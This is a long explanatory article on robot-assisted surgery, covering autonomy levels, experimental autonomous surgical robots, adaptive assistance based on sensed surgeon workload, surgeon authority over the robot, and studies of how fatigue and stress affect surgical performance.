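# Surgeon fatigue and stress, adaptive robotic assistance, and the surgeon's control of the operation

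## What do the surgeon and the robot each do during an operation?

In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon works through motorized instruments instead of holding the instruments directly. Most of it is minimally invasive, meaning the instruments and a camera, called an endoscope, enter the body through small cuts. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) report in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that surgeons used the da Vinci, a common surgical robot made by the US company Intuitive Surgical, in about 3.15 million operations worldwide in 2025.

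Adaptive robotic assistance is a proposed addition to surgical robots. Sensors would estimate how tired, stressed or mentally loaded the surgeon is, and the robot would adjust its help accordingly. Researchers have studied the idea mostly in small simulator experiments. Its merits depend on how fatigue and stress affect operating, how well sensors detect them, who decides when the help begins, and what the robot already does, which in most operations is less than people might expect from the word "robot".

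### From the hand to the instrument

One current model is the da Vinci SP, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared for sale in December. The device description, which Innolitics reproduces in its database of clearances, lists three parts. The surgeon sits at a console with a three-dimensional viewer, two hand controls and a set of foot pedals. A patient cart at the operating table holds the instruments, and a vision cart holds the lighting and image-processing equipment. According to the description, the surgeon controls "all movement of the instruments and endoscope".

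To move a grasper one centimeter to the left, the surgeon moves a hand control to the left, and sensors in the console measure the movement. A computer then calculates which joints of the robot arm must turn, and how fast, to move the grasper's tip the same way. Yip and Das (2017) point out in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* that this calculation is already a kind of automation, though the operator never sees it. Motors then turn the joints. The surgeon, who alone decides where the tip should go, watches it in the viewer and corrects any error with the next hand movement.

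The computer changes the surgeon's hand movement in two ways before it reaches the instrument. Motion scaling sets the ratio between hand movement and instrument movement. At three to one, the instrument tip moves one centimeter for every three the hand moves, so a slip of the hand shrinks to a third of its size. Tremor filtering removes the hand's small, rapid shaking from the signal and keeps the slower, deliberate motion. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* that in eye surgery, natural tremor limits the unaided hand to a precision of about 40 to 100 micrometers, while robotic systems that filter it have reached 1 to 10 micrometers.

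With three-to-one scaling, the surgeon's hand must move thirty centimeters to move an instrument ten, but the hand controls move only within a limited space. When the hands reach the end of their comfortable range, the surgeon presses a clutch that disconnects the controls from the instruments. The instruments hold still while the surgeon brings both hands back to the middle, and releasing the clutch reconnects them. In *Enhancing Cognitive Ergonomics in Robotic Surgery*, a review of the mental demands of robotic operating, Agarwal, Ang and Wong (2026) note that each of these interruptions is brief but that together they add to the surgeon's mental load. Robots can also log these interruptions. *Surgical Master Console Using General-Purpose Robot Arms* (2026) draws on recordings of 99 human gallbladder removals with another robot, the Versius. The data include the clutch, the scaling and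 whether the controls were engaged.

The surgeon must always know whether a hand movement will move an instrument. In a draft manual for the older da Vinci Si, Intuitive Surgical (2014) calls the state in which it will "following mode" and describes an icon that marks a clutched control, meaning one temporarily disconnected from its instrument. The manual also covers a two-console setup, in which the display has to show the status of the other surgeon's instruments as well.

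On many robots the surgeon also steers the endoscope, using a pedal to switch the hand controls between the instruments and the camera. Other pedals change which of three instrument arms the hands control. Agarwal and colleagues count all of this as extra mental work. They also count judging by eye how hard an instrument is pulling, which surgeons had to do because earlier da Vinci models gave no sense of touch. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, has instruments that measure force, and its Innolitics record describes an on-screen gauge that displays it.

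A second person, the bedside assistant, holds tissue out of the way, applies staples, rinses the field and suctions blood and fluid. Yip and Das observe that the assistant does this by hand, often in an awkward posture, without the surgeon's three-dimensional view or tremor filtering. On a closed console, the surgeon's head is inside the viewer, so the surgeon cannot point or exchange a glance with the assistant and has to ask for each thing through a microphone. Much of the research on robotic assistance starts with these jobs because they are routine and the surgeon already delegates them.

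### Levels of autonomy

Yip and Das sort surgical robots by how much they depend on the surgeon. Under direct control, the robot only follows commands, as the da Vinci does. Under shared control, the surgeon and the robot both control the same movement. For example, a surgeon using the Mako robot for joint replacement pushes a cutting tool through bone by hand, and the robot's arm resists when the tool reaches the edge of the planned cut. Under supervised autonomy, the robot carries out a task while the surgeon watches. Under full autonomy, it would replace the surgeon during the operation.

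Regulators and engineers more often use numbered levels of autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, 2024) applied a five-level scale to every surgical robot they could find in FDA clearances from 2015 to 2023. The table adds Level 0 from other versions of the scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Existing example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no autonomy | Nothing; the surgeon holds the instruments | Ordinary keyhole surgery |
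| 1: robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | da Vinci |
| 2: task autonomy | Carries out a preprogrammed action for one task | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a waterjet after the team completes a treatment map |
| 3: conditional autonomy | Produces a plan for the individual patient and carries it out once the surgeon approves | TSolution One, which mills bone for knee and hip implants |
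| 4: high autonomy | Decides and acts more independently, under supervision | None among the cleared robots |
| 5: full autonomy | Performs the whole operation without a surgeon | None |

Lee and colleagues found 49 robots and put 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2 and three at Level 3. Only 19 of the 49 had clinical test data.

Sources disagree about some of the levels in the table. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 article on operating-room technology, assigns bone-milling robots and laser eye surgery to Level 4 because the machine alters tissue by itself once the surgeon has approved the settings. Lee and colleagues describe what a milling robot does in the same way but assign it a different level. A technical report from the International Electrotechnical Commission, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes, avoids some of this disagreement by separately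 identifying who generates the options, who selects one, who executes it and who monitors the result. For TSolution One, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it by approving it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors. This description shows what the surgeon still controls more clearly than a "3" or a "4" does.

### What robots do in late 2026

In hospitals, surgeons directly control operations on soft organs. Yang and colleagues (July 2026) describe robots for abdominal surgery as largely teleoperated, with low autonomy, and expect the first automation to cover small tasks such as holding the camera steady. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that the da Vinci 5 gained European clearance for its force-feedback instruments in September. These instruments give the surgeon more information, but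 the surgeon still controls their movement. Intuitive also promotes the da Vinci 5 console as a way for surgeons to adjust gas pressure and electrical cutting themselves, which shifts work from staff to the surgeon without making the robot more autonomous.

Research robots have operated with much more autonomy. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, stitched bowel together in four live pigs. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that STAR's needle placement and stitch spacing were more even than those of expert surgeons in the same controlled setting. STAR relied on planning software that engineers wrote for the task, while newer robots learn from demonstrations.

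The best known of these is SRT-H, the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on eight pig gallbladders outside the body that were not in its training data, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention. Its upper layer takes in camera images and produces a short instruction in plain language, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. Its lower layer turns the instruction into movements of a da Vinci research robot. According to the team's web page for *SRT-H* (2025), the system was trained on about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. In many of these, a person deliberately put the robot into a bad position and then demonstrated how to recover. In one test, the clip applier approached two tubes at once, and the upper layer redirected it to one.

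The experiment covered only the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, though headlines described it as the whole operation. *ImitateCholec*, which describes a closely matching dataset, divides that phase into 17 tasks. Completing all 17 is hard, because even if each task succeeded 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the full sequence would succeed only about 84 percent of the time. But eight successes in eight attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 63 percent, and the experiment used tissue on a bench, which does not bleed or move with breathing.

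In 2026, Yee and colleagues tested a robot control program in live rabbits. They recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during appendix removals on four animals, trained the program on the recordings, and let it run two robot arms on four others. It completed three of the four removals, including the cut with electric current, in 15 to 34 seconds of robot control each. Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. The surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control, and could take it back at any moment. The surgeon also told the program by keypress which phase of the operation it was in, because the program's own estimate matched the surgeon's only 24.6 percent of the time. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit halted an arm during the handover, before the program had moved anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

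ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) covered another animal experiment that year, in which humanoid robots performed two gallbladder removals. According to *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), a senior surgeon steered from a console in both operations. The experiment looked more radical than the previous one but was less so, because the surgeon and the robot divided the work as they do in conventional robotic surgery.

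Outside soft-organ surgery, some robots do act autonomously on people. Bone and prostate robots are already in clinical use, and *AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery* describes a dental robot that drilled the implant sites and placed the implants in a patient's rebuilt upper jaw while tracking small head movements. Bone holds its shape, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation.

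### Fatigue, stress and workload

All these robots act on information about the patient, the instruments or the surgeon's commands. Adaptive assistance would also use information about the surgeon's own condition. Three terms for that condition are easily confused. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to perform after lost sleep, long wakefulness or sustained work. (Muscle fatigue, the tiring of a particular muscle, is separate.) Stress is the bodily and mental response to a demand that feels threatening or hard to meet. Workload is the mental effort a task requires of a person at a given moment.

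A surgeon who has been awake all night and is finishing an easy gallbladder removal has high fatigue but low workload and stress. If an artery starts to bleed, workload jumps within seconds and stress probably follows, but fatigue stays the same. A rested colleague who took over would face the same bleeding with more spare capacity. A robot that responded to fatigue would have offered help throughout the operation, while one that responded to workload would have offered it only after the bleeding started.

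Measures of fatigue can also disagree. Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire in which people rate a task they have just finished for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The ratings give a score from 0 to 100. Agarwal and colleagues cite a comparison of keyhole and robotic surgery in which the NASA-TLX showed no difference in mental fatigue, while heart measurements indicated less fatigue with the robot. Perhaps the surgeons were less tired without noticing it, or perhaps their hearts responded to something else, such as sitting down. The questionnaire was designed to rate workload, so its scores may not match a heart-based measure of fatigue.

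### Three ways to run a suction tool

Yang and colleagues suggest that during a complication, a robot could take over simple jobs such as blood suction and free the surgeon for harder ones. A robot arm with a suction tube could find blood in the camera image and remove it. Engineers could run such an arm under three different rules.

With always-on assistance, the arm removes blood whenever it appears throughout the task, regardless of the surgeon's state. With adaptable automation, the surgeon starts and stops the suction by pressing a pedal. With adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much it does, based on a sensor's estimate of the surgeon's workload. The arm starts when the estimate rises above a set threshold and withdraws when the estimate falls. The sensor's signal and the threshold rule together form the trigger.

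The arm and how well it suctions are the same in all three cases, so any advantage of the adaptive version over the always-on version must come from timing. Running the arm only some of the time might keep a moving tool out of the field during calm stretches, or keep the surgeon in practice. It also adds a new way to fail, because a wrong estimate of workload starts the arm when nobody needs it or leaves it idle during a bleed. Adaptable automation needs no estimate, but the surgeon has to remember to press the pedal at the busiest moment of the operation. Experimenters have tried suction that switches on in response to sensed workload, but only in simulation.

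### Surgeon authority

Surgeon authority is the surgeon's power to decide how the operation proceeds. For robotic assistance, this means the surgeon can start the suction arm, refuse it when the system offers suction or is about to begin, limit what it does, and stop it at any moment, with or without a reason. Limits might include keeping the arm away from a fresh row of stitches, or letting it suction but never push tissue aside.

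The cleared robots at Levels 2 and 3 protect the first two powers by design because, as Lee and colleagues note, the surgeon reviews the automated action and decides whether it goes ahead. Adaptive automation can weaken both. If a workload estimate starts the arm, the surgeon has not started it and has to refuse quickly, just after the system has judged them to be overloaded. Designers can return the decision to the surgeon, for example by having the system ask first, but this adds a question at a busy moment.

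The surgeon in the rabbit experiment had all four powers. The surgeon handed over control, could have declined to after checking the position of the instruments, limited the program to one phase at a time, and could take control back at any point. The electric current had a separate operator's interlock. The fourth rabbit's operation showed that the power to stop depends on having a surgeon present who could finish by hand, as there was when the arm halted.

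## Do tired surgeons operate worse?

Assistance that responds to fatigue can help patients only if fatigue makes surgeons operate worse. In simulators, fatigue often does, mainly by slowing surgeons down or making their movements less accurate. The evidence from hospitals is much weaker. In two large studies of daytime surgery, patients did no worse when the surgeon had worked the night before. But researchers have rarely measured how tired the surgeons were, and they know least about emergency operations in the middle of the night.

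### What 134 studies add up to

*Impact of fatigue in surgeons on performance and patient outcome* (Reijmerink, van der Laan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 134 studies of fatigue other than muscle fatigue. Surgeons worked on simulators in 24 of the studies and operated on patients in the other 110, which covered about 1.68 million operations. The reviewers sorted the studies by the effect they reported.

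| Reported effect of fatigue | Simulator studies (24) | Studies of real operations (110) |
|---|---|---|
| Worse results | 11 (46%) | 39 (35%) |
| No detectable effect | 12 (50%) | 53 (48%) |
| Better results | 1 (4%) | 9 (8%) |
| Some better, some worse | 0 | 9 (8%) |

The studies of real operations together covered 1,068 outcomes, such as deaths, readmissions and particular complications. Only 134 (12.5 percent) were worse when the surgeon was supposedly tired.

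None of these percentages measures how much harm fatigue does. If fatigue raised the complication rate from 10 to 12 percent in every hospital, a study of 1,000 operations by tired surgeons and 1,000 by rested ones would reach statistical significance only about 30 percent of the time. A reviewer would therefore classify most such studies as showing "no effect". If fatigue had no effect, 1,068 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold would still, by chance, show harm about 27 times on average. The actual count is well above that, but sicker patients at night could explain the excess as easily as tired surgeons could. Reijmerink and colleagues did not calculate an average effect because the studies differed too much in what they measured and how.

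Some simulator studies estimate how much sleep loss impairs surgeons. *A well-rested scalpel*, a commentary in favor of fatigue guidelines, puts the loss of technical performance at 11 to 32 percent. But there is no fixed way to convert a score on a simulator exercise into a patient's risk of bleeding.

The weakest part of the hospital evidence is how researchers decided who was tired. In 86 of the 110 studies they went by the time of day, and none used a direct measure such as a validated questionnaire. Going by the time of day can count a surgeon as tired at 2 a.m. even if she slept all afternoon, and can miss one who was up all night before operating at 10 a.m.

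Patients and staff also differ between night and day. *Nighttime Cholecystectomies are Safe When Controlled for Individual Patient Risk Factors*, a nationwide comparison of gallbladder removals, reports complication rates of 12 percent at night and 6.1 percent by day. The night patients had more coexisting illnesses and were more than twice as likely to be emergencies, and junior surgeons did 77 percent of the night operations. Once the researchers matched night patients with similar daytime patients, the complication rates were about the same. Bias can also make night surgery look better. In *Night-time versus daytime surgical outcomes in chronic subdural hematomas*, a study of surgery for bleeding around the brain, the unadjusted rates of good recovery were 94 percent for night patients and 86 percent for day patients.

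Simulator studies avoid most of this because every participant faces the same task, and 13 of the 24 used validated fatigue questionnaires. Of the six that tested thinking as well as manual skill, four showed a decline in both, and in three the decline in thinking was steeper. A plausible reason, suggested by Reijmerink and colleagues, is that a practiced surgeon can tie a knot almost automatically, but decisions in a difficult case always take attention.

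### Twenty surgeons at one in the morning

In *Impact of acute sleep deprivation on laparoscopic performance*, Bereuter, Fries and colleagues (2026) recorded how long people had been awake and how they moved. At the university hospital in Dresden, 20 surgeons and 55 medical students did three exercises with hand-held keyhole instruments in a training box: transferring pegs, cutting out a circle and tying a surgical knot. Sensors tracked each instrument's path and the force on the task platform. Everyone did the exercises twice, at least a day apart, once short of sleep and once rested. The researchers randomized the order so that practice from the first session would not favor either condition.

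The surgeons took the sleep-deprived test during a real shift that had started at 10 a.m. The researchers aimed to test them between 1 and 2 a.m., and the surgeons had been awake for a median of 17 hours by then. The students first trained to a set standard, then stayed awake for a median of 19 hours without caffeine, following a fixed program of walking and written exams. The researchers scheduled the rested tests for the morning. The surgeons had been awake for six hours before theirs, and the students for five.

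| Surgeons' exercise | Time, rested | Time, short of sleep | Speed of dominant hand, rested | Speed of dominant hand, short of sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg transfer | 142 s | 192 s | 7.4 cm/s | 3.1 cm/s |
| Circle cutting | 144 s | 168 s | 7.1 cm/s | 3.0 cm/s |
| Knot | 265 s | 241 s | 5.2 cm/s | 2.8 cm/s |

The sleep-deprived surgeons took about a third longer over the pegs and a sixth longer over the circle. The difference in knot times could easily have been due to chance. Their dominant hand moved at roughly half its rested speed in all three exercises, while the other hand slowed only with the pegs, from 2.9 to 2.7 centimeters per second. The force they used hardly changed. Average force fell from 0.71 to 0.65 newtons in peg transfer, and peak force did not change significantly in any exercise. A blinded observer counted the errors, and Bereuter and colleagues detected no difference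 between the rested and sleep-deprived sessions.

The students changed less, although they had been awake longer. Their non-dominant hand slowed by less than 10% in each exercise, and their dominant hand did not slow significantly. They cut the circle faster when tired, in 173 seconds instead of 196. Bereuter and colleagues suggest that a real night shift brings strains that the students' program did not reproduce, and that a few unusual individuals can sway results from only 20 surgeons.

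The surgeons moved more slowly but made no more errors, possibly because they were compensating, deliberately or not, by taking more care. The sleepiest participants may have been too tired to compensate fully. In peg transfer, peak force was 2.7 newtons for the nine surgeons who rated themselves very sleepy and 2.2 for the other eleven. Very sleepy students also pressed harder in some exercises. However, these comparisons are between different people, and the nine surgeons may also press harder when rested.

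The trial cannot separate the effect of lost sleep from the effects of the time of night and the long shift. Alertness dips in the small hours even in people who have slept, and the surgeons had been on shift for about 15 hours. The combined effect is relevant to a hospital deciding who should operate at 1 a.m., but an engineer who wants a sensor to detect sleep loss in particular would need an experiment that separated these factors.

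The error result is also weak reassurance, because a trial of this size could miss a substantial increase in errors caused by fatigue. Bereuter and colleagues did not do a power calculation, which would have estimated in advance how many participants they needed to detect a difference of a given size. One of their statistical methods, McNemar's test, compares yes-or-no results by counting the people who err in only one of the two conditions. If five of the 20 surgeons had erred only when tired and none only when rested, the exact version of that test would still not have shown a significant difference (p = 0.06).

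Some of the positive findings may be false positives, because the researchers made 48 comparisons of time, force and movement across the two groups without correcting for their number. Two or three would probably look significant by chance. After a strict correction, the surgeons' slower peg transfer would still be significant, but their slower circle cutting would not.

### Operating the day after night work

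Hospital records provide larger samples than a skills laboratory can. *Outcomes of Daytime Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (Govindarajan and colleagues, 2015) examined 38,978 patients in Ontario, Canada, who had one of 12 planned daytime procedures. Half had a doctor who had treated other patients between midnight and 7 a.m. The researchers matched each of these patients with someone who had the same procedure from the same doctor after a night without such work. This controlled for lasting differences between doctors, such as skill.

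Among patients whose surgeons operated after night work, 22.2 percent died, returned to the hospital or had a complication, compared with 22.4 percent of the matched patients. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.99, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.95 to 1.03. Even at the upper end of that interval, the rate after night work would be only about 22.9 percent, or about one extra patient in 200.

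A later American study also compared surgeons with themselves, using 498,234 daytime operations at 20 hospitals. In 13,098 of them, the surgeon had operated between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. the night before. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *operating the day after performing surgery the previous night not associated with adverse patient outcomes*, death and major complications were more common after night operating before any adjustment. When the researchers compared each surgeon's own operations and adjusted for the type of operation and the patient's age and illnesses, the rates were almost the same, at 5.89 percent after a night of operating and 5.87 percent otherwise.

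The researchers also detected no harm when surgeons had operated for six to eight hours overnight. But the confidence interval that 2 Minute Medicine gives for this group runs from 2.27 percentage points better to 0.97 points worse. With a baseline below 6 percent, an extra point would matter to patients. The researchers did not follow patients after discharge.

Both studies include only the operations that went ahead. A surgeon who felt unfit after a bad night could have canceled, postponed the hardest case or asked a colleague to take it, and the records do not show how often this happened. In the American data, daytime operations after night work were 4.7 minutes shorter on average, even after adjustment. The surgeons may have hurried, or they may have kept the easier cases. If they kept the easier cases, the reassuring result depends partly on their freedom to turn work down.

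Neither team measured sleep. Patient Safety Solutions' *Surgery Previous Night Does Not Impact Attending Surgeon Next Day* (2015) notes that the Ontario researchers took the times of surgery from billing data, though it judges their conclusion likely valid. A doctor who billed for one patient at half past midnight may have slept for six hours afterward. Grouping that doctor with others who worked until dawn makes any effect of lost sleep look smaller.

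Effort can also hide fatigue. Reijmerink and colleagues argue that surgeons try harder when a patient's life is at stake, which protects the operation for a while but strains the surgeon. *Impact of sleep deficiency on surgical performance* (Quan, Landrigan and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in real operating rooms. The researchers observed 60 fully qualified surgeons operating after more than two hours of night duty and again without it. After night duty, the surgeons made no more errors, but they took longer and were rated lower for situational awareness, decision-making and teamwork. An anesthetist, nurse or assistant can make up for some of the surgeon's fatigue by catching a slip before it reaches the patient.

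In a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Outcomes of Procedures Performed by Attending Surgeons after Night Work* (2015), critics argued that the Ontario study had tested the wrong kind of surgery. They said that tired people can still perform familiar, well-rehearsed tasks, including planned operations, but that sleep loss impairs the flexible thinking and planning that a critical situation requires. The lower decision-making ratings that Quan and colleagues recorded support this view, as do the simulator studies in which thinking declined more than manual skill.

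However, planned operations also go wrong. If tired surgeons had handled those moments much worse, some sign of it should have appeared among nearly 39,000 patients. The objection is strongest for emergency operations at night, when surgeons are most tired and decisions are least routine. Those operations are also the hardest to study, because a hospital cannot delay urgent surgery to compare tired surgeons with rested ones.

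*Surgeon 'social jet lag' poses safety risk for patients*, a medical news report from the limbic, describes a study in France that used wearable sensors to track the sleep of 38 surgeons who performed 7,117 operations. The researchers measured "social jet lag", the difference between the midpoint of a surgeon's sleep on work days and on days off. Patients' adjusted risk of a major adverse event was 36 percent higher when social jet lag was at least two hours than when it was under one hour (confidence interval 4 to 69 percent). Only seven surgeons and 342 operations were in the group with at least two hours, so a few surgeons' habits or patients could account for the result. Social jet lag also reflects irregular sleep over a month, rather than tiredness on the day of an operation.

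### The first operation of the day

In *Influence of the Surgeon's First Operation of the Day on Patient Outcomes*, Dagnino, Polazzi and colleagues (2025) found that surgeons' first patients of the day did worse than their later ones. They followed 7,979 planned operations by 44 surgeons at four French university hospitals. Of the first patients, 20.7 percent died or had a major complication, an unplanned reoperation or a long stay in intensive care, compared with 12.5 percent of later patients. If fatigue built up over an ordinary working day and harmed patients, the later patients should have done worse.

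Many surgeons schedule their hardest case first. The first patients in this cohort had more coexisting illnesses, and their operations lasted 125 minutes on average, compared with 72 for later ones. A day with only one very long operation also adds a first case to the data but no later one. When Dagnino and colleagues adjusted for the patient's risk, including the complexity of the procedure, the gap shrank from 8.2 percentage points to 3.1. After this adjustment, later patients had a 15 percent lower risk, with a confidence interval from 5 to 24 percent. Since the recorded differences explained more than half of the gap, unrecorded ones could plausibly explain the rest.

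Dagnino and colleagues acknowledge this but suggest that surgeons may also need to warm up, as athletes do. They found a higher risk for the first case, or at least a trend toward one, at every level of surgical complexity, and the pattern was stronger in short operations than in long ones. It was absent in heart and chest surgery and when a surgeon's list began after noon. The afternoon result might mean that surgeons had already warmed up on other work, but it might equally mean that they schedule their hardest cases first only in the morning.

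Given this result, hours already spent operating are a poor measure of impairment. An adaptive robot triggered by those hours would have given the least help during the operations with the worst outcomes. Fatigue could still be harmful, with an effect smaller than that of case order.

### Two hours at the console

Robotic operations can last four or five hours, so surgeons might also tire within a single case. Agarwal and colleagues write in their review that performance deteriorates noticeably after about two hours at the console. Wong, who co-wrote it, had made a similar claim with Crowe in *Cognitive ergonomics and robotic surgery* (2024). Both reviews rely on one experiment with 15 surgeons, but its data show something different.

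That experiment, reported in *The impact of tiredness on virtual reality robotic surgical skills* (Cumpanas, Bardan and colleagues, 2020), tested surgeons who had trained on a robotic simulator but had never operated with a robot. They practiced on the simulator for four hours, with a five-minute break each hour. At the start and after every hour, they did three test exercises: moving pegs, sealing and cutting small blood vessels, and stitching a sponge. The table gives their average times in seconds.

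| Exercise | Start | 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegs | 92 | 91 | 90 | 94 | 97 |
| Vessels | 102 | 99 | 96 | 105 | 120 |
| Sponge | 250 | 240 | 231 | 245 | 270 |

The surgeons worked fastest after two hours. Most of the other measures also improved or held steady until then and worsened afterward. By the end, the overall score had fallen from 84 to 77 for the pegs, from 75 to 68 for the vessels and from 66 to 56 for the sponge. While stitching, the surgeons dropped the needle or other objects an average of 0.2 times at the start, 0.1 times after two hours and 0.6 times after four.

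The mistake probably began in the original paper. In their discussion, Cumpanas and colleagues describe a significant deterioration at two hours, but their own tables show that these beginners performed best at roughly two hours and were clearly worse than at the start only by the fourth hour.

Even the later decline is less certain than Cumpanas and colleagues suggest. They report a p-value of 0.036 for the two-second improvement in peg times between the start and the second hour, although individual times had a standard deviation of more than 20 seconds. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which treats the scores as if they came from separate groups of people. With 15 surgeons, a two-second difference should not be significant on that test. It might be on a test that paired each surgeon's own scores, but the paper does not describe one.

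The experiment also had no comparison group that rested between tests, so the surgeons may have been bored with the simulator as well as tired. Experienced robotic surgeons, who can use the pedals and clutch without thinking about them, might take longer to tire, while a difficult operation without hourly breaks might tire surgeons sooner.

Lost sleep also lowered scores on the same three exercises. Cumpanas, Ferician and colleagues (2019), in *Does sleep deprivation alter virtual reality-based robotic surgical skills?*, tested 20 surgeons in training before and after an 18-hour overnight shift in which they slept 2.75 hours on average. Their scores fell from 82 to 79 for the pegs, from 71 to 66 for the vessels and from 63 to 52 for the sponge. Instrument collisions during stitching rose from 2.4 to 8.4. About a week later, the trainees scored almost identically on two mornings separated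 by a normal night's sleep.

The researchers detected no increase in errors among the Dresden surgeons, who took their test partway through the night and used instruments they knew. These trainees had finished the whole shift and had never operated from a console. Their performance fell most on the hardest exercise, as expected if fatigue mainly affects tasks that still demand attention. However, this study has the same statistical problem as the four-hour experiment, and everyone took the tests around the shift before any others.

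Evidence from real robotic operations is thin and mixed. *"Single-Surgeon" versus "Dual-Surgeon" Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy and Pelvic Lymph-nodes Dissection* summarizes research on robotic removal of the prostate. One team gave surgeons a computerized attention test and found that they concentrated less well after longer periods at the robot's console. Two other teams studied operations done one after another and found that results did not get worse. One of them found no link between the order of the operations and how often cancer cells remained at the cut edge. A surgeon's attention might therefore decline measurably without any visible effect on the patient, although no team in that summary tested both attention and patient results in the same operations.

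A robot might also make a tired surgeon's work feel easier even if it doesn't adapt to the surgeon. In *Can robotic assistance mitigate the negative impact of sleep deprivation on surgical performance in microsurgical tasks?*, people with no experience of robotic surgery made fine surgical joins by hand and with a robot. Those who had slept badly rated working by hand as more demanding, but poor sleep did not significantly affect ratings of the robotic work. However, participants generally rated the workload higher with the robot, so using an unfamiliar machine may have been demanding enough to mask any effect of poor sleep.

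## Does stress harm a surgeon's performance?

Stress can rise and fall within minutes, while fatigue usually builds up over hours or days. Most researchers who have created stress in simulators, by hurrying people, distracting them or staging a crisis, report clumsier work. In real operations, researchers can only observe stress as it occurs, and two of the main hospital studies suggest opposite effects. In one, a surgeon in California made more slips during his more stressed minutes. In the other, patients in Lyon, France, had fewer major complications when the surgeon's heartbeat suggested more stress at the start of the operation.

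### Simulated crises

*The effects of stress on surgical performance* (Tam, Bateman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 19 studies of short-term stress. Fifteen used simulators and four took place in real operations. In most of the simulator studies, people under stress moved their instruments farther and less smoothly, took longer or made more errors.

In one of the clearest tests, Zheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 30 medical students to a stressful or a calm version of a keyhole peg-transfer exercise. In the stressful version, a simulated patient's condition steadily worsened until the heart stopped, while an observer distracted the student and urged more speed. The stressed students moved both hands faster and more jerkily, and they scored lower for instrument handling and respect for tissue. Their instruments also traveled farther as the pressure grew. Because assignment was random,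 the stressful version probably caused these differences. But Zheng and colleagues did not measure the students' stress, and the instruction to hurry could alone explain why their hands moved faster.

Moorthy and colleagues staged a more realistic emergency in 2006. Twenty trainee surgeons were partway through a simulated procedure when a blood vessel unexpectedly began to bleed. The researchers timed how long each trainee took to find the source, control the bleeding and close the tear, and measured the blood loss. Junior trainees were slower, and their patients lost more blood. They were more likely to apply clamps blindly, or to concentrate on closing the tear while the patient was still bleeding. Senior trainees spoke to the team more often, but their teamwork was otherwise no better.

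The juniors' mistakes might have come from panic or from inexperience. Everyone in the experiment faced the bleed, so there was no calm session for comparison. The juniors may not even have been more stressed, because Tam and colleagues write in their text that the juniors reported more stress but list stress as "not measured" in their table.

Most participants in these experiments were beginners. Seven of the 15 simulator studies tested medical students, and another six tested trainees. The two studies of surgeons had different results. In one, 13 surgeons did keyhole exercises in quiet conditions, with background noise, with a second mental task, under instructions to hurry, and with all three pressures at once. They made more errors under every pressure and performed worst under all three. In the other, 18 surgeons removed a simulated gallbladder while sensors measured their skin resistance,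 which falls when people sweat. Those with a lasting stress reaction moved their instruments along longer paths but had fewer failures such as torn vessels and missing clips. Longer instrument paths are therefore a doubtful measure of harm to a patient.

Several of the experiments also mix stress with workload, because a second mental task takes up attention whether or not it feels threatening. Poolton and colleagues partly separated the two in 2011, when they had 30 medical students do a peg exercise under time pressure, under evaluation, and while doing another task. The students found time pressure more stressful than evaluation or the ordinary exercise. But their times and instrument paths were worst when they had two tasks to do, so divided attention harmed their performance more than feeling stressed did.

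Some researchers saw no decline. Ten trainees repaired a simulated blood vessel about as well during a crisis as without one. Another 21 did keyhole exercises at different room temperatures, and found the heat distracting but performed no worse. Seeing unpleasant pictures made no significant difference to the performance of 30 medical students. In another experiment, 53 students used a robotic simulator with classical music, death metal or no music playing. Their blood pressure was lower with classical music, but their scores were about the same.

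Tam and colleagues suggest that the heat and the music were too mild to provoke much stress. They may be right, but this is hard to test unless researchers measure stress separately from performance. According to the review's table, five of the 15 simulator studies did not measure stress. The music experiment did measure blood pressure, which changed without any visible effect on skill.

There is less evidence on how stress affects teamwork and decisions. In one study of real operations, 15 trainees and fellows (surgeons in specialist training) who reported more stress received lower ratings for situational awareness. But they rated their stress after operating, so a case that went badly could have affected their answers. Tam and colleagues found no study showing that a surgeon's stress affects what happens to patients.

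### One surgeon, minute by minute

Grantcharov, Boillat and colleagues, in *Acute mental stress and surgical performance* (2019), compared stress and mistakes within real operations. They followed one surgeon at Stanford Hospital for two months. He wore a shirt that recorded his heartbeat during 25 procedures, and an observer who did not know the heart readings reviewed video of 19 keyhole operations on the stomach. The observer counted "events", meaning anything that injured the patient or risked doing so, such as a grasper slipping and tearing the surface of the bowel. Each operation had about 24 events on average, so most of them cannot have had serious consequences.

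The researchers estimated stress from heart rate variability (HRV), the variation in the time between heartbeats. At rest, the vagus nerve keeps slightly speeding and slowing the heart. Under stress its influence weakens and the beats become more regular, so lower HRV suggests more stress. One of the two measures they used, the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), captures how much each gap between beats differs from the next:

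RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between neighboring gaps)

If three gaps last 700, 720 and 690 milliseconds, the successive differences are 20 and 30, and the RMSSD is about 25 milliseconds, close to this surgeon's average. The other measure, SDNN, is the standard deviation of all the gaps in a period.

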